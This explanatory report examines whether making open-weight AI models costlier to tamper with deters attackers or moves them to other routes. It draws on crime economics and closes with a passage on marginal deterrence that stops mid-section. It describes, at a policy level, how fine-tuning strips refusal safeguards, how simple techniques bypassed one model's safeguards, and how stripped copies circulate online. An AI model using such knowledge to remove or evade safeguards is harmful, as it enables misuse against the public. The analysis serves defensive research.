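# When Costlier Tampering with Open AI Models Stops Attackers and When It Moves Them Elsewhere

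## Open models, tampering and the attacker's alternatives

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are the numbers that turn a user's request into an answer. Developers usually build safeguards into such a model before they publish it, to stop it from helping with harm. For example, they may have trained it to refuse certain requests, or it may lack the dangerous knowledge. Tampering means altering a downloaded copy so that its safeguards no longer work.

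No existing safeguard holds against unlimited effort, so developers try to make tampering harder. Tamper resistance is the amount of money, time, data and skill an attacker needs to make a model's dangerous ability available. The added difficulty protects people only if it changes what attackers do. Some may give up, while others may make the extra effort or get the same help elsewhere. No study has yet measured how often each of these happens. The relevant evidence comes from economic theory, crimes such as car theft that have been made harder to commit, laboratory tests, records of misuse and estimates.

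### What a developer gives up on release

Most of the strongest models are closed. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a scale that runs from models no outsider can use to fully open ones that come with their training data and code. Open-weight models are towards the open end, but many are not "open source" in the usual sense, because the developer publishes the weights and withholds the data and training code.

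A developer that keeps its model's weights private has control over every request. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes what a careful company might do with a hosted assistant. The company checks the identity of new customers. One classifier, a program that sorts harmful text from harmless, reads each request, and another reads each reply. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a ban, and in the worst cases a report to the police. The company also fixes newly found weaknesses in its safeguards every day.

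All of this depends on the request passing through the company's machines. Someone who runs a copy on their own computer sends the company nothing. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user can trivially disable them. The filters still guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and give honest businesses something to build on, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models.

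A developer also cannot take back an open model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, can delete its copy of a model, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A motivated attacker can still find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere.

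### Refusal and ignorance

What remains after release is whatever the developer has built into the weights, and there are two main ways to build it.

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests late in its development, after it has already learned from an enormous body of text that includes dangerous material. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place. Earlier research, quoted at the start of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that such late training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. More training in the opposite direction can remove the wrapper.

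The other approach keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents in the training text, and in one version a small classifier then separated the worrying ones from ordinary biology. They discarded what the filters caught and trained the model on the rest. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training. An attacker who downloads such a model has to teach it the missing subject, which is more work than restoring access to knowledge it already has. In their tests, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with safeguards added afterwards.

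Filtering training data also has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous text when someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool. According to Casper and colleagues' reading of the research, filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as abusive language. It is an open question whether filtering can remove skill at breaking into computers without also removing skill at defending them.

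Neither approach is permanent, because enough fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude that practical defences "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". How onerous it must be depends on who the attacker is and what else they could do.

### Why training steps are not a price

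Researchers usually report tamper resistance as a number of training steps. In each step, software runs a batch of example texts through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. A safeguard that resists 1,000 steps still works after 1,000 such adjustments towards harmful behaviour.

Counting training steps is convenient in a laboratory, but it is a poor guide to what an attack costs. A step has no fixed size. The longest attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran used 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 30,000 tokens a step. Another team might use ten times as many tokens per step, or a tenth as many. The cost of a step also rises with the size of the model and varies with the cost of hardware. The count also omits the attacker's other work, such as collecting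 examples to train on, learning to use the software, repeating failed attempts and checking the quality of the answers.

Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they think it is unclear whether getting the training data is much of an obstacle. If the data are easy to get, a defence that multiplies the number of steps by ten might raise an attacker's bill from $5 to $50, which would deter almost nobody. If they are scarce, tampering is harder than the step count suggests, especially for people who know too little to recognise good data.

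The reported step counts tend to be too high. Developers often say their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, whereas outside testers find that the best withstand several hundred. Both Casper and colleagues and *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that tests models and defences against a common set of attacks, note this gap.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) offers a more useful measure for a related problem, attacks that leave the weights alone and rely on the wording of requests. It scores each attack by the computing power it uses. The computing power needed to breach a model varied up to about fivefold with the category of harm. The paper proposes that defenders make the minimum needed high enough to deter realistic attackers. That is the right kind of goal for tampering too, but it requires some knowledge of how much difficulty realistic attackers will tolerate and where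 they will go when tampering becomes too difficult.

### Other routes to the same help

A route is one way for an attacker to get the help wanted. Someone who finds a well-protected open-weight model too costly to tamper with has at least seven others:

- A model released with few safeguards may need no tampering at all: Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, though they work for Anthropic, a competitor.
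- An older or smaller model is less capable, but it stays available for download and may be good enough for a modest job.
- A specialised scientific model, trained on data such as protein sequences instead of general text, may help with one technical step and nothing else.
- A hosted closed model is often more capable, but the attacker has to get past its monitoring, and for the models most skilled at finding security holes OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.
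- Stolen weights would give the attacker a closed model without any monitoring, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.
- Training a model oneself avoids everyone else's safeguards, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.
- Working without AI means falling back on textbooks, search engines, existing software and other people.

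An attacker's next-best alternative is whichever of these the attacker considers best. Switching to it because the preferred route has become costlier is called substitution, or displacement in criminology.

Step counts also miss the ease of reusing someone else's tampering. One person can strip a model of its safeguards and post the result, and everyone after that only has to download it. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels meaning that someone had removed their safeguards, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). For a popular model, then, what matters may be how hard tampering is for the most skilled hobbyist willing to share the result.

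Developers and regulators make a similar comparison when they talk about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. If an equally capable model is already available without safeguards, a new model adds little risk even if attackers strip its safeguards, so making it tamper-resistant achieves little. Tamper resistance can do real good when the new model is far ahead of anything else attackers could get, because those who fail to strip its safeguards must settle for something worse.

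Such a lead may not last long, because the alternatives keep improving. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that in mid-2026 two leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed a broader range of abilities. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, as similar overall to a closed model from the previous December.

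Bengio and colleagues caution that judging models by marginal risk can miss a large increase in total risk. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so every model in a long series can look acceptable compared with its predecessor.

### Paying, switching, carrying on or giving up

Suppose a fraudster has been using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed to write convincing scam letters in a language they do not speak. If the next version's safeguards are much harder to remove, four things can happen.

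The fraudster may pay the higher cost and carry on, switch to another, perhaps clumsier, model, or proceed without AI by hiring a translator or sending worse letters. They may also drop the scheme because no remaining route is worth its cost, and only this outcome is full deterrence. An attacker's switching point is the cost at which they stop paying and move to the next-best alternative. It can be far below the cost at which they would give up altogether.

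Attackers who switch to another tool or carry on without AI may still do less harm. A weaker model writes letters that fewer victims believe, and a human translator is slow, must be paid and might tell someone. If a fraudster moves to a hosted model, the company can read the requests. This benefit disappears if the substitute is just as good, and switching could increase harm if the attacker finds a more capable one.

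Even an attacker who goes ahead with tampering has fewer resources left for the attack. Clymer and colleagues include this effect in a model of novices who misuse a hosted assistant, where time spent evading safeguards comes out of each novice's limited total. A novice with ten weeks who loses three to the safeguards has the same chance of success as one who spends seven weeks with an unprotected assistant. Tampering with an open model would probably take up a smaller share of a long project than evasion does, because the attacker has to remove the safeguards only once, while evading a hosted assistant's safeguards takes time with each new batch of requests. Clymer and colleagues also assume that novices make the same requests of the same assistant however strong its safeguards are, so their model doesn't account for attackers who switch to an alternative.

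### Four tiers of attacker

Whether an attacker gives up or moves elsewhere depends heavily on their money, skill and persistence. An attacker tier is a group of people or organisations roughly alike in all three.

The casual user acts on curiosity, spite or impulse. They have an evening to spare, no special skill and little wish to spend money, so even small obstacles can deter them. Bengio and colleagues judge that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but a copy with the safeguards already removed spares them most of the trouble.

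Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. They count something as an attempt at large-scale harm only if the person works on it for more than two weeks. Tampering that costs tens of dollars would take well under 1% of that budget. If anything about tampering stops a serious lone novice, it is more likely to be the skill required, or the difficulty of telling whether the altered model's answers are correct, than the price.

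A profit-seeking criminal group, such as a fraud ring or a ransomware gang, has some skill and can hire more. It can spread the cost of tampering over many victims. It has no loyalty to a particular model and will switch to a cheaper supplier of equal quality.

The top tier of attackers consists of states and equally well-funded bodies. They can use every route on the list, including training a leading model and stealing one from a well-defended company, which almost no one else can do. Research that Bengio and colleagues cite indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. For an organisation that can consider spending hundreds of millions of dollars on its own model, tampering with someone else's will be a negligible expense unless the cost rises by several orders of magnitude.

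## Theory: how an attacker chooses between routes

Economists usually explain crime as a choice between ways of spending time and money. Gary Becker gave this idea its standard form in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. In his account, a person commits an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. Criminals may want the same things as other people, but their benefits and costs differ.

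"Expected" has its mathematical meaning here: each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Becker writes the expected benefit of an offence as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the offender's income from the crime (including any pleasure in it), p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed as a sum of money, and U converts money into satisfaction. Suppose a burglary brings in $1,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $3,000 fine. The burglar keeps $1,000 nine times in ten and loses $2,000 the tenth time, for an average gain of $700. A burglar who cares only about the average will go ahead unless the same hours of honest work pay more than that.

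Becker wanted to know how much a society should spend on catching and punishing offenders, so the essay concentrates on p and f. Tamper resistance instead raises the cost of committing the offence. It has little effect on p or f, because nobody is likely to notice someone altering a model on their own computer. *The Economics of Hacking* (Hui and Zhou, 2020), a review of research on computer crime, includes the cost of committing the offence in Becker's condition by subtracting it from the hacker's gain.

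The theory also allows for substitution. In Becker's account, how often a person commits one kind of crime depends partly on how much other crimes pay and how severely the courts punish them. Becker also cites evidence that offenders move between offences. Hui and Zhou describe research that found limited evidence that domestic law enforcement deterred hackers, and some indication that American law had led them to launch attacks from abroad.

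### One attack, three routes

The same reasoning works when an attacker has several routes to choose from. The payoff from each one is

payoff = chance of success × value of success − cost of the route − fixed cost of the attack

The fixed cost is what the attacker must spend or risk on every route, such as the expense of finding victims and opening bank accounts, and a possible prison sentence. The attacker takes the route with the highest payoff, or drops the attack if every payoff is negative.

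Suppose, for illustration, that a fraud succeeds 50% of the time with a tampered model, 35% with an alternative model and 10% without AI. Tampering costs $200, the alternative model costs $50, and the fixed cost is $1,500. A successful fraud is worth $20,000 to a gang, $10,000 to a lone fraudster and $4,000 to a dabbler with few contacts.

| Route | Chance of success | Cost of the route | Gang's payoff | Fraudster's payoff | Dabbler's payoff |
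|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered model | 50% | $200 | $8,300 | $3,300 | $300 |
| Alternative model | 35% | $50 | $5,450 | $1,950 | −$150 |
| No AI | 10% | $0 | $500 | −$500 | −$1,100 |

All three attackers choose to tamper. Now suppose the developer makes tampering costlier. Each extra dollar takes a dollar off the gang's payoff, and at a tampering cost of $3,050 the payoff is down to $5,450, the same as with the alternative model. This is the gang's switching point. The fraudster's is $1,550. In general,

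switching point = difference in the chance of success × value of success + cost of the alternative

which for the gang is 0.15 × $20,000 + $50. The fixed cost drops out because the attacker pays it either way.

Below the switching point, the safeguard costs the gang money but doesn't protect its victims, unless the gang has so little money that it must cut back on the rest of the attack. Once the gang switches, its chance of success per attempt drops from 50% to 35%, a relative fall of 30%. Raising the cost of tampering further, say from $4,000 to $400,000, would have no more effect on this gang, because it has already stopped using the model.

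Real attackers place many different values on success, so the benefit of hardening grows gradually as tampering gets more expensive. When tampering costs $2,000, for example, attackers who value success at less than $13,000 no longer use the tampered model, but the gang still does.

The dabbler gives up once tampering costs more than $500, because switching to the alternative model would lose the dabbler money. The dabbler is a marginal attacker, someone so close to indifference that a small rise in cost changes the choice. Such attackers are a narrow group in this example, since only those who value success at between $3,400 and about $4,430 would tamper at $200 and then give up as the cost rose. A tampering cost of about $715 stops all of them, and further hardening only moves the more ambitious attackers to the other model.

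If the alternative model did not exist, the same safeguard would do far more. The fraudster would give up once tampering cost more than $3,500, because working without AI would lose money. The gang would go on tampering until the cost passed $8,000 and then work without AI, succeeding one time in ten instead of one in two. (An attacker who changes route may also change crime, perhaps for a more harmful one, which the formula leaves out.)

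Ordinary policing can also make an attacker give up instead of switching models. Suppose the police added a 10% chance of a punishment that the fraudster would pay $20,000 to avoid. The fixed cost would rise by $2,000, to $3,500. The fraudster would still profit from tampering if it cost $200, so the threat of arrest would not be enough on its own. But using the alternative model would now lose money, so once tampering cost more than $1,500, the fraudster would give up rather than switch, as they would have done without the policing.

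Attackers can respond to higher costs by reducing their effort, which a model with only an all-or-nothing choice leaves out. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a contest in which an attacker and a defender search for the same security hole. The defender first commits to a level of investment, and the attacker then decides how much effort to make. The attacker makes no effort if searching costs enough relative to the value of the prize and the attacker's skill at searching.

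The decline toward that point is uneven. By the paper's formula, an attacker whose costs are a quarter of the deterring level still has a 50% chance of breaking in, and one whose costs are half that level has a 29% chance. Better defence can at first make an active attacker work harder to keep up. However, the attacker in this model has only one route, so they can't shift their effort to another.

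### The most that tamper resistance can achieve

While the alternative model is available, no safeguard on the protected model can reduce the gang's chance of success below 35%. The benefit of tamper resistance is therefore at most the difference between the attacker's chance of success with the same model unprotected and with the next-best alternative.

The gap can be zero when an equally capable model is openly available. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) notes, in discussing restrictions on access, that malicious users can then "simply turn to this alternative". If the alternative model in the example also succeeded half the time, everyone's switching point would be $50, and hardening would not change the number of successful frauds.

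An attacker could in principle train an equally useful model without safeguards, so the cost of doing that is a second limit on what anyone has reason to pay for tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who will not use a large fraction of the computing power that went into the original training, because anyone who could use that much could train their own model. It aims to withstand smaller attacks, such as 500 steps of further training.

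The gang in the example would switch to the alternative model at $3,050, far below the cost of training a leading model. In practice, that training cost matters as a limit only for states and a few large companies, although it falls over time.

Henderson and colleagues aim for this second limit. They want models that are so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". They measure a released model's remaining usefulness to an attacker by how much less computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance from that model than from a blank one. A perfect defence would reduce this difference to zero.

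Starting from scratch can be very easy, as Henderson and colleagues found when preparing their experiment. They wanted to stop a small language model from learning to identify a person's gender from a short biography, while keeping its ability to identify the person's profession. But with "he" and "she" left in the text, a model with no pretraining learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from just ten examples, so the pretrained model had almost no advantage for a defence to remove. They had to make the pronouns neutral for the test to be meaningful. Some harmful tasks are similarly narrow. If a small, cheap model can learn one, it makes little difference to an attacker that a large model is hard to adapt or was expensive to train.

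An attacker may also be able to build a replacement by training a new model on the protected model's outputs. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a paper on image generators, excludes this kind of copying from its tests on the grounds that no defence built into a model's weights can withstand it, even in principle. Such copying usually costs less than the original training, so it lowers the limit further.

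Hardening can also lead attackers to develop new routes. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) studies attacks on future mobile networks, where attackers can use known methods or spend resources developing a new one. Stronger defences make the known methods unprofitable for more of the ordinary attackers. They also increase what a highly capable attacker gains from inventing a way around them.

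The gang faces a similar incentive. If tampering costs $10,000, the gang uses the alternative model and expects to make $5,450. A new trick that cut the cost of tampering back to $200 would raise this to $8,300, so the gang would pay up to $2,850 for a trick that was worth nothing before the developer hardened the model. Someone who could sell it to a hundred such gangs might earn $285,000.

Attackers can also combine routes. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that they will have both a weaker open model without safeguards and a stronger hosted model. A tampered model may be more useful to them as a supplement than on its own.

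### When one person pays for everyone

The example assumes that an attacker tampers with a model again for each fraud, but in reality they can tamper once and use the altered model as often as they like. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* illustrates the difference with tools that people apply to their pictures to protect them from AI, and image generators trained to support those tools. An attacker can try to remove the protection from each picture, which takes work every time and loses some image quality. Or they can retrain the generator once and then use it on any number of pictures.

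Spreading the cost over many frauds raises the switching point a lot. If the fraudster plans 20 frauds and the alternative model costs $50 each time, the switching point is $31,000 for the whole series, compared with $1,550 for a single fraud. Computer crime is well suited to such repetition. Hui and Zhou note that mass attacks such as phishing can reach thousands of devices at little extra cost per victim, and that hackers reuse methods that work. In some software, 5% of exploited security holes account for about 95% of the attacks.

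The cost can be spread over other people too. If a developer raised the cost of tampering to $100,000, well above the gang's switching point, the gang would still use a tampered model that someone else had paid for and posted. So the cost has to deter the person most willing to tamper and publish, and what the typical attacker would pay matters much less.

Preventing anyone from publishing a stripped copy is much harder than deterring most attackers. Suppose 1,000 people have the skill to remove a model's safeguards, and each decides independently whether to do so and post the result. If hardening cuts each person's chance of going ahead to 1%, the chance that nobody does is less than one in 20,000. At 0.1% each, somebody still publishes a copy about 63% of the time.

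The person most willing to publish an altered model may have no interest in crime. Hui and Zhou cite a 2002 survey of more than 200 hackers, in which 34% said they hacked to solve puzzles or challenges and only 4% gave money as their main motive. The survey is old and self-reported, so it is weak evidence about today's criminals. It is more relevant to hobbyists, who may be attracted to a safeguard because it is reputed to be unbreakable. Publishers' audience also includes people who aren't planning serious harm. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that several accounts on X described using altered models to generate pornography.

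Digital media have a similar weakness. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and colleagues, studies the networks through which people share copied discs, files and passwords. Once an unprotected copy of a film is circulating, the difficulty of copying the disc no longer matters to viewers.

Even after someone shares a stripped model, other users still have to find a copy, trust that it works and contains nothing malicious, and run it. Running it can be expensive. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose Chinese developer, Moonshot, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised AI chips. A lone novice could download such a model, stripped or not, and be unable to use it.

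The problem is also less severe when few people want the particular ability that tampering restores. Refusals annoy many users, so plenty of people will volunteer to remove them. Far fewer want to teach a model the weapons-related biology that its developer filtered out. Doing so may also cost more, because good training material can be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite a figure of over $200,000 for creating WMDP, a collection of test questions and related texts that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Genuinely dangerous material may require expertise that is harder to find. But here too, one person can assemble the material and publish it for everyone else to train on.

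### Delay

A safeguard that eventually fails may still give defenders time to prepare, and Commey offers a way to calculate how much. The paper is about whether a laboratory should release a powerful model at all, given that determined adversaries may obtain something comparable anyway, but the same calculation applies if tampering is one of their routes.

Each route in Commey's model has a rate, which determines how soon it is likely to produce an adequate model. If a route has a rate of 0.5 a year, the attacker can expect to wait two years for it. An attacker who pursues several independent routes needs only the first one that works, so the rates add up:

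expected wait = 1 ÷ (rate of route 1 + rate of route 2 + …)

For sophisticated adversaries, Commey uses an illustrative total rate of 0.95 a year, which gives an expected wait of 1.05 years. Suppose this total consists of 0.5 for tampering with a new open-weight model, 0.3 for the release of a similar model without safeguards and 0.15 for theft. A safeguard that nobody could remove would close the tampering route and leave a total of 0.45. The expected wait would rise to 2.22 years, and the chance that the adversary gains the ability within a year would fall from 61% to 36%. A safeguard that only halved the rate of tampering would raise the expected wait to 1.43 years.

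The other routes therefore limit the delay, just as they limit the fall in success. However strong the safeguard is, the average wait can't exceed 2.22 years while both routes stay open. If the unprotected release could also be prevented, theft would be the only remaining route and the average wait would be 6.7 years.

These figures probably overstate how much closing a route delays an adversary. Commey also considers adversaries who choose how much effort to put into finding a substitute. The equation for their best level of effort implies that an adversary who loses one route will work harder on the rest, which raises the remaining rates.

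The model also makes the simplifying assumptions that each rate is constant over time and that the routes are independent, so no single event can speed up several of them at once. In practice, a fall in the price of computing could make both tampering and training a new model easier. The model also assumes that an adversary either has an adequate substitute or has none, which excludes cases like the alternative model in the fraud example, which works but succeeds less often. Commey describes the numbers as illustrative and lists the time sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute among the quantities that nobody has yet measured.

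Commey also considers safeguards that skilled attackers can remove. He assumes that sophisticated adversaries strip the safeguards from an open-weight model without losing anything. Opportunists, who act mainly because a tool is easily available, may not bother. The safeguards also hinder legitimate users, such as security teams that need to analyse an attack. In Commey's calculation, releasing a model with removable safeguards is better than releasing it with minimal restrictions if the opportunistic misuse they prevent outweighs the hindrance to defenders and any other lost benefits. The calculation also includes any difference in lasting harm between the two releases, since neither can be undone.

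In the main example, Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13%. With those values, open release with safeguards does much better than open release with minimal restrictions. Commey then varied 13 inputs and compared four policies, including keeping the model closed and giving selected defenders early access. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open release with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6% and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey tested and don't estimate how often each policy would be best in practice. When opportunistic misuse is rare, safeguards prevent little, and minimal restrictions can be the better choice.

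The 62% is an assumption, and it could be far too optimistic if copies of the model with the safeguards already removed are available. Removable safeguards deter opportunists best when such copies are hard to find or run.

### Attackers who don't calculate

All these models assume that attackers compare their options and choose the best. Witte and Witt (2000), in *Crime Causation*, concede that a discipline built on rational behaviour "may be at something of a disadvantage" in explaining crime. Becker had already written that the theory does not assume perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". The theory will correctly predict the direction of change if people tend to do less of something as it becomes costlier. The exact switching points are less reliable, because they depend on details that real attackers may not know or care about.

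An attacker who has never heard of the alternative model cannot switch to it. In that case, the fraudster would keep tampering after the cost passed $1,550 and give up altogether at $3,500. If the fraudster knew about the alternative, they would switch to it at $1,550, and their success rate would fall by only 30%. Attackers can also be wrong about tampering itself. Someone who assumes that altering a model requires a computer science degree will never find out that it costs $200.

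A small obstacle can seem large to an impatient attacker. Suppose tampering takes ten hours of tedious work on top of the $200. A patient fraudster who values an hour at $20 puts the total at $400 and goes ahead. An impatient one who would pay $150 to avoid each hour puts the total at $1,700, which is above the switching point, and uses the alternative model.

Habit can keep an attacker from switching routes. Someone used to a hosted chatbot may never consider running a model at home, and someone who already has a tampered model may keep using it after a better option appears. Habits like these probably matter most for casual users, who have little to gain from looking for alternatives.

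Other departures from the model make attackers harder to deter. Becker took the crime statistics of the time as a sign that offenders like risk, because they responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. A fraudster who likes risk might carry on without AI at a 10% chance of success, even though he would lose $500 on average. Hui and Zhou also report that hackers tend to vary their methods and the regions they attack, whereas a hacker interested only in profit would specialise. Such hackers may change routes for variety, even if the cost has not changed.

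Commitment to a cause is the most serious of these complications. The payoff formula can represent a committed terrorist as someone who values success very highly. If they valued it at $2 million, the switching point in the example would be about $300,000, and they would carry on without AI if no model were available. But nobody can observe this value directly, and a theory that can explain any behaviour by assuming a high enough value does not predict much. The terrorist's budget may be a better guide than their willingness to pay. A lone novice with less than $30,000 cannot spend $300,000 on tampering, however committed they are, and would have to use a cheaper route or find someone to share the cost.

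## Theory: marginal deterrence and the choice between greater and lesser harm

Offenders decide how much harm to do as well as how to do it. A polluter can dump one barrel into a river or fifty, and a kidnapper can release the victim or kill them. Marginal deterrence means keeping more harmful acts costlier for offenders than less harmful ones, so that they have a reason to stop at the lesser harm.

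Marginal deterrence is a much older idea than the economics of crime. *Deterrence's Difficulty* (Katyal, 1997) quotes Cesare Beccaria, who argued in 1764 that if two unequal crimes carry the same punishment, nothing discourages people from committing the greater one when it offers a greater advantage. Jeremy Bentham wanted punishments to give the delinquent "a motive to stop at the lesser".

### Why a thief might stop at a small theft

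Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay first published in 1970, explains why the state should not punish every crime as severely as possible. Becker's theory seems to favor doing so, because heavier punishments cost the state little and would let it spend less on police. But if the penalty for stealing five dollars is the loss of a hand, the thief may as well steal $5,000, and if the penalty for a minor assault is death, the attacker has no reason to stop short of murder.

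Stigler's condition for avoiding this compares how fast two things grow as thefts get larger. Let p be the chance that a theft succeeds, Q the amount stolen and F the punishment if the theft fails. The thief has no incentive to steal more as long as

rise in p × Q ≤ rise in (1 − p) × F

The left side is the increase in the thief's expected gain, and the right side is the increase in the expected punishment.

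Suppose a thief can take $1,000 from a till or $5,000 from a safe, with a 90% chance of success and a $5,000 fine for failing either way. The till brings in $900 on average, less an expected fine of $500, which leaves $400. The safe leaves $4,000, so the thief chooses the safe. The till becomes the better choice only if the fine for robbing the safe is more than $41,000, because the expected fine must rise by more than the extra $3,600 that the thief expects to gain.

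Lowering the thief's chance of success is an alternative to raising the fine. If a better lock and keener detectives cut the chance of success with the safe to 60%, a fine of just over $6,500 is enough. Stigler expects the state to be more tenacious in pursuing people who commit larger crimes, and the owners of large properties to pay for much of their own protection.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in *Law, public enforcement of* that making penalties rise steeply with harm can conflict with the aim of preventing crime altogether. Suppose the courts can't collect more than $38,000 from anyone. At the original 90% chance of success, robbing the safe is then worth $700 on average, and the thief will prefer the till only if the fine for robbing it is below $2,000. But a fine that low tempts other people. Someone who can't open safes and could earn $500 honestly in the same time would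 leave the till alone if the fine were $5,000 but rob it if the fine were $1,900.

The problem is worst at the top of the scale, where no heavier punishment is left. The American judge Richard Posner defended the death penalty for murder, arguing that armed robbers facing life imprisonment would otherwise have no further reason not to kill. Katyal replies that a murderer who already faces execution has little legal reason not to kill again.

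### When penalties should not rise with harm

Economists have since found cases in which the best penalties are all equal. Steven Shavell's *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) shows that whether penalties should be equal depends on how the state catches offenders. A police officer at the roadside, for example, may notice someone littering, speeding or running a red light. When the same effort catches every kind of offender, the chance of being caught is the same for each act, so penalties have to rise with harm.

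If the state can instead direct its effort at particular acts, it does best to set the same penalty for all of them. In the theft example, it could set the maximum fine for both thefts and assign more detectives to thefts from the safe. The expected punishment would still rise with the size of the theft, because safe-robbers would be more likely to get caught. Equal penalties can therefore preserve marginal deterrence, as long as something else discourages the worse act more.

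In Shavell's model, offenders choose one act at the outset. Friehe and Miceli (2014), in *Marginal Deterrence When Offenders Act Sequentially*, consider an offender who commits one crime and then decides whether to commit a second. In their example, a kidnapper's only reason to kill the victim is to improve his chance of escaping punishment. A heavier penalty for kidnapping strengthens that reason, so a lower one can save lives even when the state can direct its enforcement effort at particular crimes.

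In the numerical example, the maximum fine is 10 and the best fine for the first crime is about 6, even though at most 2.3% of offenders would go on to the second crime. As the harm from the second crime shrinks, the best fine for the first approaches the maximum.

Dilip Mookherjee and I.P.L. Png (1994) published a more general model in which some people gain more from crime than others. The state catches all offenders at the same rate and can't punish anyone beyond some maximum. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo describe the results in *Marginal deterrence at work* (2019). Penalties should rise with harm, and the state may do best to leave some minor acts legal. When catching offenders becomes more expensive, the state should catch fewer of them and reduce the penalties for middling crimes. The worst crime already carries the maximum penalty, so the state can keep people from moving up to it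 only by making middling crimes more attractive.

If everyone gained the same amount from crime, a graduated schedule would serve no purpose in this model. The state would permit everything up to a certain level of harm and impose the maximum penalty on anything worse.

### Raising the price of one crime and feeding another

Katyal regards marginal deterrence as one case of substitution between crimes. Stigler's thief chooses between a small theft and a large one, but a higher penalty for theft could lead the thief to fraud or drug dealing instead. The offender compares the benefit minus the expected punishment for each crime, much as an attacker compares the payoffs of different routes. A penalty that reduces one crime may therefore do less good than it seems to, and may even cause harm if the crime that replaces it is worse.

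Katyal's main example is crack cocaine. In the 1980s the US Congress set a minimum sentence of five years for possessing five grams of it. A similar sentence for heroin required about 20 times that weight, which was 80 to 400 times as many doses because a dose of heroin is smaller. Both users and dealers therefore had a reason to switch from crack to heroin.

The evidence for a switch from crack to heroin is weak. In one national survey, the share of final-year school students who had ever used crack fell from 5.4% in 1987 to 3.3% in 1996, while the share who had ever used heroin rose from 1.2% to 1.8%. But the survey changed its heroin question for half the students in 1995, and a separate household survey found a slight fall in heroin use. Katyal suggests the switch only as a possibility and says that nobody had studied the connection.

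Katyal also describes penalties that an offender suffers only once. Neighbours who call someone a drug dealer rarely adjust their disapproval to the amount sold. A person who has lost their reputation over a single sale can sell much more with little further damage to it. Tampering may work in a similar way.

### Do lawmakers and offenders behave as the theory says?

Stigler thought that American penalties made little sense. For example, the maximum fine for illegally cutting freight rates could be ten times as high for a barge operator as for a trucker. Crinò and colleagues later tested whether prison sentences fit Mookherjee and Png's model. Their data came from a 2004 survey of American prisoners, with complete information on 8,071 of them, whose crimes went back as far as 1953. They ranked the crimes by severity using the federal sentencing guidelines.

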